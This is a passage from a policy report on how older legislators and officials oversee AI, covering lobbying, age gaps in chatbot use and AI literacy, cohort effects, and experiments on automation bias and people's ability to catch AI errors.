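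The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants. The evaluators could see problems that a company leaves out of its briefings, but the government would first have to find enough qualified people. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

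### When the advice comes from the companies

Companies supply expertise to legislators who have little of their own. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in the US, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million combined, according to Transformer. The total of $48.5 million is slightly more than OTA's last budget in today's money and about three times the US center's 2026 funding. Much of the lobbying money went on subjects other than AI, so the comparison exaggerates the imbalance on AI. But the total leaves out other ways of gaining influence, such as paying for research or events.

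A company's briefing can be accurate even when the company has a stake in the issue. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the example of Nvidia, which has many chip experts but also makes its money selling chips. A legislator learns little when Nvidia says that limits on chip exports will backfire, since it would probably say so anyway, but she would learn a lot if it admitted that a limit was working. This reasoning protects her from being misled, but it doesn't give her the facts she needs to write a good rule. She needs to get those from a source with no stake in the answer, or at least one with the opposite stake.

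Landa (2019) raises the more basic difficulty that Lupia and McCubbins's approach turns the problem of getting knowledge into the problem of finding knowledgeable, trustworthy people. The chair no longer has to judge the fraud detector herself, but she has to judge the people who do, and a confident manner or an impressive job title may mislead her.

The problem is worse in AI because many of the people who know most about it work for the companies, or used to. The UK institute's leaders have included people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Collin Burns, the US director who was removed after four days, was a respected former Anthropic researcher, and the administration's hostility toward that company apparently contributed to his removal. An official who treats a past employer as proof of bias will turn away much of the available talent, but ignoring an adviser's past employer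 may mean missing a real conflict of interest. To judge whether an adviser is biased, the official has to evaluate what the adviser actually says, which takes some AI literacy.

This kind of oversight probably doesn't take much knowledge of AI. The chair in the example needed to ask what counts as an error, who chose the cases, what the test left out, and who would lose money if the answer were different. Auditors ask similar questions about budgets, and a legislator with 30 years of experience in hearings may be better at asking them than a newcomer who uses AI every day, although she may also have spent those years relying on the same few advisers.

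Even good advisers need to know what their boss wants. Hammond says that congressional staff often come to him with no more direction than "my boss wants to do something on AI". An expert can explain the options and their probable effects to such a legislator, but someone in the office still has to decide which harms matter most.

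## How large the age gap is and whether it will close

Older people clearly use AI less than younger people do. Few researchers have tested how much people of different ages know about AI, but the results so far suggest a much smaller gap in knowledge than in use.

### How many older people use AI

The size of the gap depends partly on who counts as a user. For the Pew survey, Gottfried and colleagues counted anyone who said they ever use chatbots. In *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, counted people aged 16 to 74 who had used generative AI in the previous three months. In *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, the AI team at the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich countries, uses web traffic to estimate how many people visit the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini websites each month. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*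 (2025), Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues surveyed 1,906 Italian speakers who volunteered after seeing the questionnaire in newspapers, on social media or in messages from people they knew.

| People covered | Who counts as a user | Younger group | Older group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2026 | Ever uses chatbots | 66% (18–29) | 23% (65+) | 43 |
| EU residents aged 16–74, 2025 | Used generative AI in the past three months | 64% (16–24) | 7% (65–74) | 57 |
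| People in over 30 countries, 2026 | Visited a leading chatbot's website that month | Over 50% (25–34) | About 8% (65+) | Over 42 |
| Italian-speaking volunteers, 2025 | Used chatbots in the past year | 92% (18–34) | 61% (65+) | 31 |

The web estimate misses people who use only an app, and the EU survey leaves out everyone over 74. The Italian volunteers are unusual because about 80 percent of them used chatbots, whereas Eurostat found that only 20 percent of Italians had used generative AI. But 69 percent of the volunteers had degrees, which makes them more like judges and legislators than a random sample of Italians would be.

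Use of generative AI differs more by age than by education, income or gender. In OECD figures from January 2026, the gap is 53.6 percentage points by age, about 21 points each by education and income, and 4.2 points between men and women.

Comparing the age gap with the gender gap makes age look more important than it is. The age gap is usually measured between the youngest and oldest groups, leaving out everyone in between, while the gender gap is measured between two halves of the population. Splitting Pew's sample at age 50 gives about 63 percent against 33 percent, a gap of 30 points instead of 43. Older people also have less schooling on average, so the age gap includes part of the education gap.

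Generative AI use also varies greatly by country. The Brussels Times' *AI use in young Europeans surges, widening gap with older generations* (2026) reports that 44.1 percent of Romanians aged 16 to 24 used it in 2025, compared with 48 percent of Danes aged 16 to 74.

Older people who use chatbots use them less often than younger users do, but sometimes for serious purposes. Dividing Pew's figures by the share of users in each age group shows that about 30 percent of users aged 65 and over use a chatbot every day, compared with 47 percent of users under 30. About 48 percent of the older users have asked a chatbot for medical advice, compared with 41 percent of the younger ones. The older users are a small group, so the difference on medical advice may be due to chance.

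Many older people also use AI without opening a chatbot. In the Pew survey, 38 percent of people 65 and over said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and another 14 percent weren't sure whether they did. People who don't know that AI wrote a summary have no particular reason to check it for the mistakes AI tends to make.

### Whether the gap closed between 2024 and 2026

In Pew's surveys, chatbot use rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 66 percent in 2026 among adults under 30, and from 12 to 23 percent among people 65 and over. Both groups gained 11 points, so the gap stayed at 43 points. But it narrowed in relative terms, since the younger group was 4.6 times as likely as the older group to use chatbots in 2024 and 2.9 times as likely in 2026.

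The odds ratio is a third measure. The odds are the number of users for each non-user, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's:

2024: (55 ÷ 45) ÷ (12 ÷ 88) = 9.0

2026: (66 ÷ 34) ÷ (23 ÷ 77) = 6.5

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups either stayed the same or shrank, depending on the measure, but the gap between people aged 30 to 49 and those 65 and over grew. The second comparison is more relevant to oversight, because few legislators or agency heads are under 30, and the people who might replace an older official are more likely to be in their forties.

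| Groups compared | Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 and 65+ | Difference in points | 43 | 43 |
| | Ratio | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| | Odds ratio | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| 30–49 and 65+ | Difference in points | 29 | 38 |
| | Ratio | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| | Odds ratio | 5.1 | 5.2 |

People in their thirties and forties nearly caught up with the youngest adults over these two years and pulled further ahead of the oldest. Whether Pew's data show the age gap in AI closing or widening therefore depends on which age groups are compared.

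The difference in percentage points between age groups is the right measure for estimating how many more AI users a younger legislature would have. The ratio of the two groups' rates is less useful for tracking the gap over time, because it approaches 1 as both groups approach 100 percent, even if one is years behind.

The odds ratio suits the S-shaped curve that Rogers described for the spread of innovations. In the simplest version of that curve, the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount every year:

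ln(share ÷ (1 − share)) = speed × (year − year in which half the group are users)

If two groups follow the same logistic curve a few years apart, the odds ratio between them stays constant, while the percentage-point gap first widens and then narrows. Measured by the odds ratio, people 65 and over are catching up with adults under 30 but not with people aged 30 to 49.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how far behind the oldest group is. That group's log odds rose from −1.99 to −1.21 in about two years, or 0.39 a year. At that rate, it would take almost five years to gain the 1.87 needed to reach the 66 percent of today's youngest adults (log odds of 0.66). If use among adults under 30 also kept rising at its recent rate, about 85 percent of them would be users by then, leaving a gap of about 20 points. Two surveys are a weak basis for a forecast, and each percentage has a margin of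 error of at least a few points.

Pew also changed its question. In 2024 it asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, and in 2026 it asked about the chatbots people use now. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would count as a user in the first survey but probably not in the second. Use may therefore have grown more than the figures show. The change could also make the age gap look wider or narrower, depending on which age group gave up more often.

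The web-traffic estimates don't have this problem, and they also show older people gaining. Between February 2024 and February 2026, the share of chatbot visitors aged 35 and over rose from 38 to 48 percent, so the growth factor for visitors in that group was about 1.5 times that for visitors under 35: (48 ÷ 38) ÷ (52 ÷ 62) ≈ 1.5. But people aged 35 and over are largely of working age, so these figures fit Pew's finding that the middle-aged gained most.

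### The gap among people with jobs

Most older people don't have jobs, unlike most people who oversee AI. In the OECD's figures, 41.1 percent of employed people use generative AI, compared with 12.5 percent of retired and other inactive people. But 36.7 percent of unemployed people also use it, so being of working age, or expecting to need AI in the next job, may matter more than having a job now.

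Comparing workers of different ages is a better test, because older workers probably resemble their younger colleagues more than retired people resemble students. Among employed Americans, 41 percent of those under 30 use chatbots for tasks at work, as do 43 percent of those aged 30 to 49, 29 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 18 percent of those 65 and over. The gap between the youngest and oldest workers is 23 points, about half the gap in the whole population, and the odds ratio is 3.2 instead of 6.5. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because workers who use chatbots only at home count as users in the population figures but not in the workplace figures.

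Young workers in Europe are probably more likely to use generative AI at work than workers overall, although the figures for the whole population are almost equal across ages. According to The Brussels Times, 15.8 percent of people aged 16 to 24 used it professionally in 2025, compared with 15.1 percent of everyone aged 16 to 74. These figures include people without jobs, and many young people are still in education. If 35 percent of the young and 60 percent of the whole population had jobs, which is roughly right for the EU, then about 45 percent of young workers used AI at work (15.8 ÷ 0.35), compared with 25 percent of all workers (15.1 ÷ 0.60).

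The size of the gap also depends on the tool. Pew found that 61 percent of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19 percent of people 65 and over. For Microsoft's Copilot, which many employers provide with their office software, the figures are 17 and 10 percent, and 19 percent of people aged 50 to 64 use it. If an agency gives all its staff an AI tool, older staff may take it up more readily than surveys of ChatGPT would suggest. This fits the research on UTAUT, in which employer support had a stronger effect on older workers' use.

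In a Eurostat survey, 64 percent of people who don't use AI said their main reason was that they didn't need it, and 14 percent said they didn't know how to use it. But 40 percent of the Italian volunteers named a lack of competence as an obstacle. These figures aren't for older people alone. A retired person who sees no need for a chatbot may well be right, but a legislator about to vote on an AI bill has an obvious reason to try one.

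Education should narrow the gap among overseers further. In the EU, 49 percent of people with a high level of formal education use generative AI, compared with 22 percent of those with little or none, and most senior officials have degrees. The Italian survey shows how such a group might look, with 61 percent of its volunteers aged 65 and over using chatbots. Volunteers for a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than other graduates, so this figure is too high for older graduates in general. The odds ratio between the Italian survey's youngest and oldest groups was about 7, much the same as in the Pew survey. The percentage-point gap is smaller among the volunteers mainly because nearly all the young ones use chatbots, so their rate can't go much higher.

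For these reasons, Pew's 23 percent is probably too low for older members of Congress. The earlier estimate that an age limit of 80 would add about nine chatbot users relied on that figure, so the true gain might be even smaller.

### Confidence

Confidence varies with age even more than use does, but the gap is much smaller among people who use chatbots. Pew found that 31 percent of adults under 30 were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, about five times the 6 percent of people 65 and over. Those figures include people who don't use chatbots, who make up 77 percent of the older group. Among users alone, about 47 percent of the youngest adults (31 ÷ 66) were that confident, less than twice the 26 percent of the oldest (6 ÷ 23).

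Some older people know too little about chatbots to judge their own ability. Seventy percent of people 65 and over had heard at least a little about them, compared with 95 percent of adults under 30. Twenty percent of the older group had heard a lot, compared with 66 percent of the younger group.

### What tests of knowledge show

Because tests of AI literacy are scarce, researchers often have to use people's confidence as a substitute for their knowledge and assume that they judge themselves accurately. *GLAT* (2024) cites a review that found 13 self-report scales for AI literacy and only three based on performance.

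Some of the best evidence on age comes from a study of smart homes, *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults* (Jagemann, Baudisch and colleagues, 2026). AI literacy was a side question, but the study measured it with both a test and a self-rating. In early 2024, 300 people aged 18 to 69 answered 31 questions about AI, each with four possible answers. They also rated, on a six-point scale, how far they agreed that "I have a solid understanding of artificial intelligence." Quotas for age, gender and place of residence made the sample resemble the German population. On average, participants got about 41 percent of the answers right, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

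Older people rated themselves clearly lower but scored only slightly lower. The researchers reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The last column below converts each correlation into the average difference between someone aged 25 and someone aged 65.

| Measure | Correlation with age | Older person's average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | −0.29 | 1.1 points on the six-point scale |
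| Test score | −0.12 | 1.5 questions out of 31 |

Relative to how much people vary on each scale, the gap in self-ratings is almost two and a half times the gap in scores. With only 300 people, the true gap in scores could be anywhere from almost nothing to about three questions.

Gender may explain part of this small gap, because older participants were more likely to be women, and women scored somewhat lower than men. The published correlations imply that, with gender held constant, the link between age and test score weakens from −0.12 to about −0.06, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The link between age and self-rating would weaken only to about −0.21.

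People's ratings of their own understanding of AI barely predicted their test scores, with a correlation of 0.12. Of the half of participants who rated themselves highest, about 54 percent would also be in the top half on the test, compared with 50 percent by chance. A single question is a crude measure of how people see themselves, which weakens any correlation with it. But answers to the same question were much more closely related to how much people said they enjoy exploring new technology, with a correlation of 0.61 between the question and a questionnaire on that topic.

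Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, found no relationship between age and knowledge. They gave 514 people in Germany, aged 18 to 74, a test of 51 multiple-choice questions, some new and some taken from earlier tests and online courses. The correlation between age and score was 0.01. The correlation with a short version of the MAILS self-report questionnaire was only 0.04. The participants came from an online panel and had an average age of 33, so very few were as old as a typical senator. The result is good evidence that 50-year-olds in such a group know about as much as 25-year-olds, but it is weak evidence about anyone over 65.

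Education was more closely related to test scores than age was in both studies. Its correlation with scores was 0.24 in Jagemann and colleagues' study and 0.31 in Markus and colleagues' study, where graduates averaged 31 correct answers and non-graduates 27. A 65-year-old judge may do better on such a test than a 25-year-old who left school early, though neither study reports scores for judges.

Self-ratings and test scores are also weakly linked among teachers. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave schoolteachers a self-rating questionnaire and a test designed around the same four skills. The correlation was still low, which can't be explained by the two measuring different subjects. Some groups of teachers overestimated their skills, while others underestimated them.

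The age gap in the whole population is probably larger than these correlations suggest, especially after 70. All three studies tested only people who could answer a questionnaire, and the two German ones recruited from panels whose older members are probably more at ease with technology than others their age. Jagemann and colleagues also excluded 155 of their 455 participants for rushing or failing an attention check. The bias in who was tested matters less for overseers, who also tend to be educated and online.

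The test questions are a bigger concern. The test that Jagemann and colleagues used was written mainly for university students, and *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* notes that some of its items could count as advanced knowledge, such as telling supervised from unsupervised learning (training a system with or without labelled examples). The chair of a legislative committee can manage without that distinction, but she needs to know what a vendor might leave out of an error rate, which these tests barely cover. Tests can also be too easy. The review finds signs of a ceiling effect in SAIL4ALL, a test for the general public that its developers tried on three UK samples. If most people get nearly everything right, the scores can't show how much the age groups differ.

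There is strong evidence that older people use AI less and feel less sure of it, but only weak evidence that they would do worse on a test of what they know about AI. A study that settled the question would include people in their seventies and eighties, reach some of them offline, and use questions closer to what overseers do.

### Age, period and cohort

Even a perfect measurement of the age gap wouldn't show whether it will last. A 70-year-old may use AI less than a 25-year-old because she is 70 (an age effect) or because she was born in 1956 and learned to work without computers (a cohort effect). Events such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also change behavior across all age groups at about the same time (a period effect).

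Retirement is a plausible age effect, since people who stop working lose many of their reasons to learn new software. Failing eyesight is another. If effects like these explain the gap, today's young users will also use AI less when they are old, and the gap will last. If the gap is a cohort effect, today's young users will keep their habits as they age, and the gap should close as they replace today's older people.

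A single survey can't separate the two, because everyone aged 70 in 2026 was born in about 1956. Repeating the survey every year helps less than one might expect. Suppose that use depends on all three influences in a simple way, leaving out a constant:

use = a × age + p × year + c × birth year

Since age = year − birth year, the sum (age − year + birth year) is always zero. Adding any multiple of it, k, therefore changes nothing that a survey could detect:

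use = (a + k) × age + (p − k) × year + (c + k) × birth year

For example, suppose that in every survey each additional year of age lowers use by 1 point, and that use among people of any given age rises by 2 points a year. Two quite different explanations fit these results exactly:

| | Effect of growing a year older | Effect of each calendar year | Effect of being born a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
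| Explanation A | −1 point | +2 points | None |
| Explanation B | None | +1 point | +1 point |

Explanations A and B both predict that each person's use will rise by 1 point a year for as long as these trends continue, so even following the same people for years wouldn't show which is right. Their predictions differ if the general rise stops, for instance because everyone who wants AI already has it. A 50-year-old's use would then fall by 20 points by age 70 under explanation A, but stay the same under explanation B.

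Researchers can choose between such explanations only by adding an assumption from outside the data, such as that growing older has no effect of its own before retirement, and their answer depends on whether that assumption is right. But trends are rarely perfectly straight, and bends in them can help show which explanation is correct. For example, a sudden drop in use at 65 in every survey, whatever year people were born, would suggest that retirement is the cause.

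Pew's two surveys show that chatbot use among older people can rise without a new generation reaching old age. Use among people 65 and over rose by 11 points in two years. If one person in eight in the 2026 group had turned 65 since 2024, and these newcomers used chatbots at the 2024 rate for people aged 50 to 64 (25 percent, against 12 percent for people 65 and over), their arrival would have raised the group's share by (25 − 12) ÷ 8, or less than 2 points. Deaths among the oldest would add a little more. Most of the rise must have come from people who started using chatbots between the surveys, whether or not they were already 65 in 2024.

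The distinction matters more for overseers than for the public, because many overseers keep working past the age when most people retire. An 80-year-old senator, for example, still has a job and staff who can show her a new tool. If retirement explains much of the gap, that explanation mostly doesn't apply to her, but if the cause is having learned to work before computers, it applies to her as much as to anyone born in the same year.

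### What happened with the internet

The internet spread through the same age groups a generation earlier. Pew's surveys of American adults covered most of that period:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 70% | 61% | 46% | 14% |
| 2021 | 99% | 98% | 96% | 75% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups took two decades to fall from 56 points to 24. People 65 and over didn't reach 70 percent, the level for young adults in 2000, until about 2019.

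Internet use among people 65 and over rose by 61 points between 2000 and 2021. Most people in that age group in 2021 had been between 44 and 64 in 2000, when roughly half of people that age were already online. So about 35 of the 61 points came from people who were already online in 2000 and then reached old age, and about 25 came from people who started later. The split is approximate, partly because internet users tended to be richer and probably lived longer. Among people under 65, the ages at which most people work, the age gap in internet use almost disappeared.

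The odds ratio would be misleading here. It rose from about 14 in 2000 to 33 in 2021, even though the gap in percentage points more than halved. When 99 percent of a group are users, the odds depend almost entirely on the remaining 1 percent, so an odds ratio is most useful while a technology is still spreading.

Chatbots could spread faster among older people than the internet did, because three quarters of them already had the internet by 2021 and don't need to buy anything new. The five-year estimate from Pew's two surveys would be consistent with this. But households eventually needed the internet for banking and government forms, and nobody yet needs a chatbot in that way. If most older non-users still feel no need for one, their use could level off well below that of the young.

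Wider internet use also didn't make people equally skilled, as Hargittai's work on the second level of the digital divide showed. AI is changing faster than the web did, so a 45-year-old caseworker who becomes good at checking a chatbot's summaries in 2026 may face different systems at 65. Younger colleagues will have to learn those systems too, so his age will put him at a disadvantage only if he learns them more slowly or has less reason to try. Surveys of who uses chatbots today can't show whether either will be true.

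## Whether knowing more about AI helps people catch its mistakes

An age gap in AI knowledge would make older officials worse at oversight only if that knowledge helps people tell wrong outputs from right ones. Many experiments have tested how people respond to AI advice, but few measured both what participants knew about AI and how well they caught its mistakes, and hardly any also compared age groups.

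### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. Two reviewers each reject 8 of the 10 wrong outputs, but the first also rejects 9 of the 90 correct ones, while the second rejects 45. The reviewers would score the same if judged only by the errors they caught.

Signal detection, mentioned earlier, has one measure for how well reviewers tell right from wrong (d′, or "d prime") and another for how readily they reject (c):

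d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they reject. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones no better than chance. A negative c means the reviewer rejects outputs readily.

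| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Second | 8 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| A coin toss | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 0 | 0 |

If the first reviewer became as suspicious as the second without getting any better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, she would reject about 9 of the 10 wrong outputs and 24 of the 90 right ones. For each extra error she caught, she would reject about 11 more right outputs. That could be a good trade-off if a missed error puts someone in hospital and a false alarm only means a second look, but a bad one if every rejection delays a benefit payment by a month.

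Experiments that count only one kind of mistake can therefore be misleading. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so a participant who ignored everything it said would have looked like an excellent overseer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, and recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and scoring responses to both.

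People can also come to trust AI more without getting better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75 percent of the time. With one version of the interface, participants overrode 44 percent of the wrong advice and 32 percent of the right advice. With another, they overrode 35 percent and 23 percent. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′, barely differed between versions (about 0.3 and 0.4). They made more correct decisions with the second version because they followed more advice, and most of it was right.

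Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will get good results without showing this ability. That person would also accept any serious mistake the system made.

Most people seem to be poor at telling when AI is wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analyzed 10 datasets with more than 41,000 judgments on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and whether an offender would be rearrested. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people kept their answer 80 percent of the time if the AI was wrong and 66 percent of the time if it was right. These figures give a d′ of about 0.4, half that of the second reviewer above.

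People who did well on a task without AI also did well with it, but Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in how strong and weak performers used the AI's advice. The strong performers seem to have done better mainly because they were more often right in the first place, which fits the view that domain expertise matters more than skill with AI.

The researchers propose an arrangement that makes more use of such expertise. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The second person could be a senior specialist who never uses AI. When the researchers recombined the existing judgments this way, the results were 4.5 percentage points more accurate than when people decided with the AI's advice. The arrangement requires a second opinion in between 22 and 49 percent of cases, depending on the task.

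This arrangement is worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with the first person, the second person sided against it 47 percent of the time, whereas 80 percent of people who saw its advice after answering kept their own answer. The arrangement improved accuracy because the second person accepted more of the AI's right answers, which were far more common than its wrong ones. An agency that cared most about avoiding the AI's errors might prefer the ordinary arrangement, even though it leads to more mistakes overall.

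### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Both over-reliance and undue distrust have killed people in war. In 2003, mistakes by the automated tracking and identification system of the Patriot missile contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

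*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on AI knowledge and reliance. In a simplified identification task, about 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether a military aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten real rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

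Each participant also received a score for "AI background". Experience with AI and programming made up 40 percent of the score, and familiarity with AI from sources such as news or friends made up another 40 percent. A two-question quiz counted for only 20 percent because it was so hard; 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. The results followed the predicted curve. People with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to a peak of 25 percent among people with more background, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most.

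The fall at the top is less certain than it looks. Apart from the other influences that the researchers held constant, their formula for the overall score is:

log odds of changing the answer = constant + 1.289 × background − 1.547 × background²

This formula reaches 16 percent only at a background score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 it gives about 19 percent, close to the rate for people with no background. The curve peaks at 0.42 (1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547)), and more than three quarters of participants scored below that. So under the formula, most people would change their answers more often if they learned a little more about AI. In the raw averages, the peak is at a lower score, near the typical one, so it's unclear how much someone has to know before reliance starts to fall.

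If the curve is right, a short introduction to AI could make the committee chair more inclined to accept a system's recommendations. That would be an improvement if the recommendations are right, but the main result can't show whether they are, because it counts every changed answer alike, whether the change corrected a mistake or introduced one. It therefore measures people's readiness to take advice more than their ability to tell good advice from bad (d′).

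Another result comes closer to measuring whether people catch AI's mistakes. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, about half of the relevant changes that those with little AI background made on AI advice were corrections, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with a lot. This is the study's best evidence that knowing about AI helps people use it well. But it comes from one subgroup, and the share of corrections also depends on how often people's first answers were wrong. Someone who got most of the first answers wrong and then followed advice at random would also make mostly corrections.

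Participants ranged from 18 to 93 years old, which makes this one of the few experiments on AI reliance that can be used to study age. With factors such as education and practice scores held constant, age made almost no difference to how often people changed their answer after AI advice. The published estimate rounds to zero and implies a difference of less than 2 percentage points between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old. Older participants could still have been better or worse than younger ones at telling when the advice was wrong.

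The experiment took place in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Participants also saw only a one-line recommendation, whereas a current system might give a fluent explanation of why the aircraft was hostile.

### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the 2022 experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets scored 0.41 on AI background, and the civilians scored 0.25. Fourteen percent of the cadets answered both quiz questions correctly.

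The researchers looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features for themselves. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, with differences such as age and sex held constant. (The paper also gives 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but those are shares of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong.)

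The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly an adviser had been tested. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when the AI or human analyst had undergone "extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. The civilians changed theirs in 11.7 and 11.4 percent. A good regulator spends much of its time asking how well systems have been tested, so this difference between the groups may be as relevant to oversight as the difference in how often they followed wrong advice.

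The cadets in the experiment knew more about AI than the other participants and made fewer mistakes, but something other than that knowledge probably explains most of the difference in mistakes. If AI knowledge were the main reason, better-informed people within each group should also have done better. However, AI background didn't predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for whether someone was a cadet. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect of AI knowledge.

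One possible explanation is skill at the task. The cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, and the civilians 52 percent. Someone who can see that the tail is the wrong shape can reject the AI's answer without knowing anything about AI. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill, because someone who would get 65 percent right in the long run will usually get anywhere from two to five right.

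Selection could also matter. West Point chooses its students carefully, and only 45 percent of the invited cadets completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit. Those who did may have taken the task more seriously than members of the public answering another online questionnaire. The civilians also came from nine countries, and only some were American.

Kahn and colleagues find military training the most interesting explanation. Cadets learn to make decisions under pressure, take classes that cover the limits of AI, and know that they may one day have to act on its advice in combat. The researchers say they can't prove that training made the difference. Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would be a better test, because both groups have passed the same selection process.

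The surveys were also taken three years apart, which makes them harder to compare. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on technology and most of the public still knows little about AI. Their first reason applies to people's ability to identify aircraft but not to their attitude to AI advice. By 2025, many people had seen a chatbot make something up, so civilians surveyed then might also have been warier of AI advice.

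The paper reports that the cadets were no better than the other group at accepting right advice, which both groups rejected in about 45 percent of rounds. But this figure probably doesn't measure rejection of good advice, because it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. If the AI was right in about half of the rounds, people would have had to reject nine tenths of its right advice to reach 45 percent. The experiment therefore shows that cadets followed wrong advice less often, but not whether they were better at judging advice or just less willing to change their answers.

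### Confidence and receptivity

Knowing about AI could even do harm if it makes people overconfident. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people in the United States solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. They got 13.0 right on average, compared with 9.5 for people who had solved the same problems without AI in an earlier study, but they thought they had got 16.5 right. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so as a group they did not reduce its mistakes.

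Part of the reason may be that participants hardly engaged with ChatGPT. According to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Finnish computing research institute HIIT, most rarely sent it more than one message per problem, and often just pasted in the question and accepted the answer.

Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI higher tended to overestimate their scores more, but the correlation was weak (0.21). It implies that someone one standard deviation above average in self-rated understanding would overestimate their score by about 1.6 problems more than someone one standard deviation below. Participants with higher self-ratings didn't solve more problems, and they weren't better at telling which of their answers were right. Participants in general were rather bad at this. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, there was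 only about a 62 percent chance that the person felt surer of the right one, compared with 50 percent from guessing.

The researchers say that higher AI literacy goes with less accurate self-assessment, and one of them, Robin Welsch, said that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they measured AI literacy by self-report. People who overrate their knowledge of AI probably overrate their logic scores too, whatever they actually know. In the German study of smart homes, people's ratings of their own AI understanding barely predicted their test scores. The other two parts of the researchers' questionnaire, on critically appraising AI and using it in practice, had no clear link with overestimation.

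A second experiment rewarded 452 people for judging their own performance accurately and found the same pattern. The repeated result makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't solve the problem with self-report.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found something similar among school students using AI on a science task. Their ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how well they managed their use of the AI nor how well they did on the task. An agency that chose reviewers for their stated confidence with AI would probably do little better than choosing at random, and might pick people who are slow to suspect their own mistakes.

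Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel avoided this problem in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) by testing what people knew about AI. In a series of studies, those who knew less were generally more willing to use it. They were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. Their greater willingness didn't come from thinking AI more capable or more ethical. The link between knowledge and willingness weakened or disappeared for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities.

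These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Horowitz and Kahn, whose least informed participants were warier of AI than those who knew a little. The studies may disagree because they measured different things. The score in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft study mostly reflected experience and familiarity, and the outcome was whether people changed an answer they had already given. Tully and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to use AI. People can want to use AI, for example to write poetry, and still keep their own answer when it contradicts what they see.

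In both studies, people who knew a lot about AI were less enthusiastic about it than people who knew a little, but neither finding establishes that they catch more of its mistakes.

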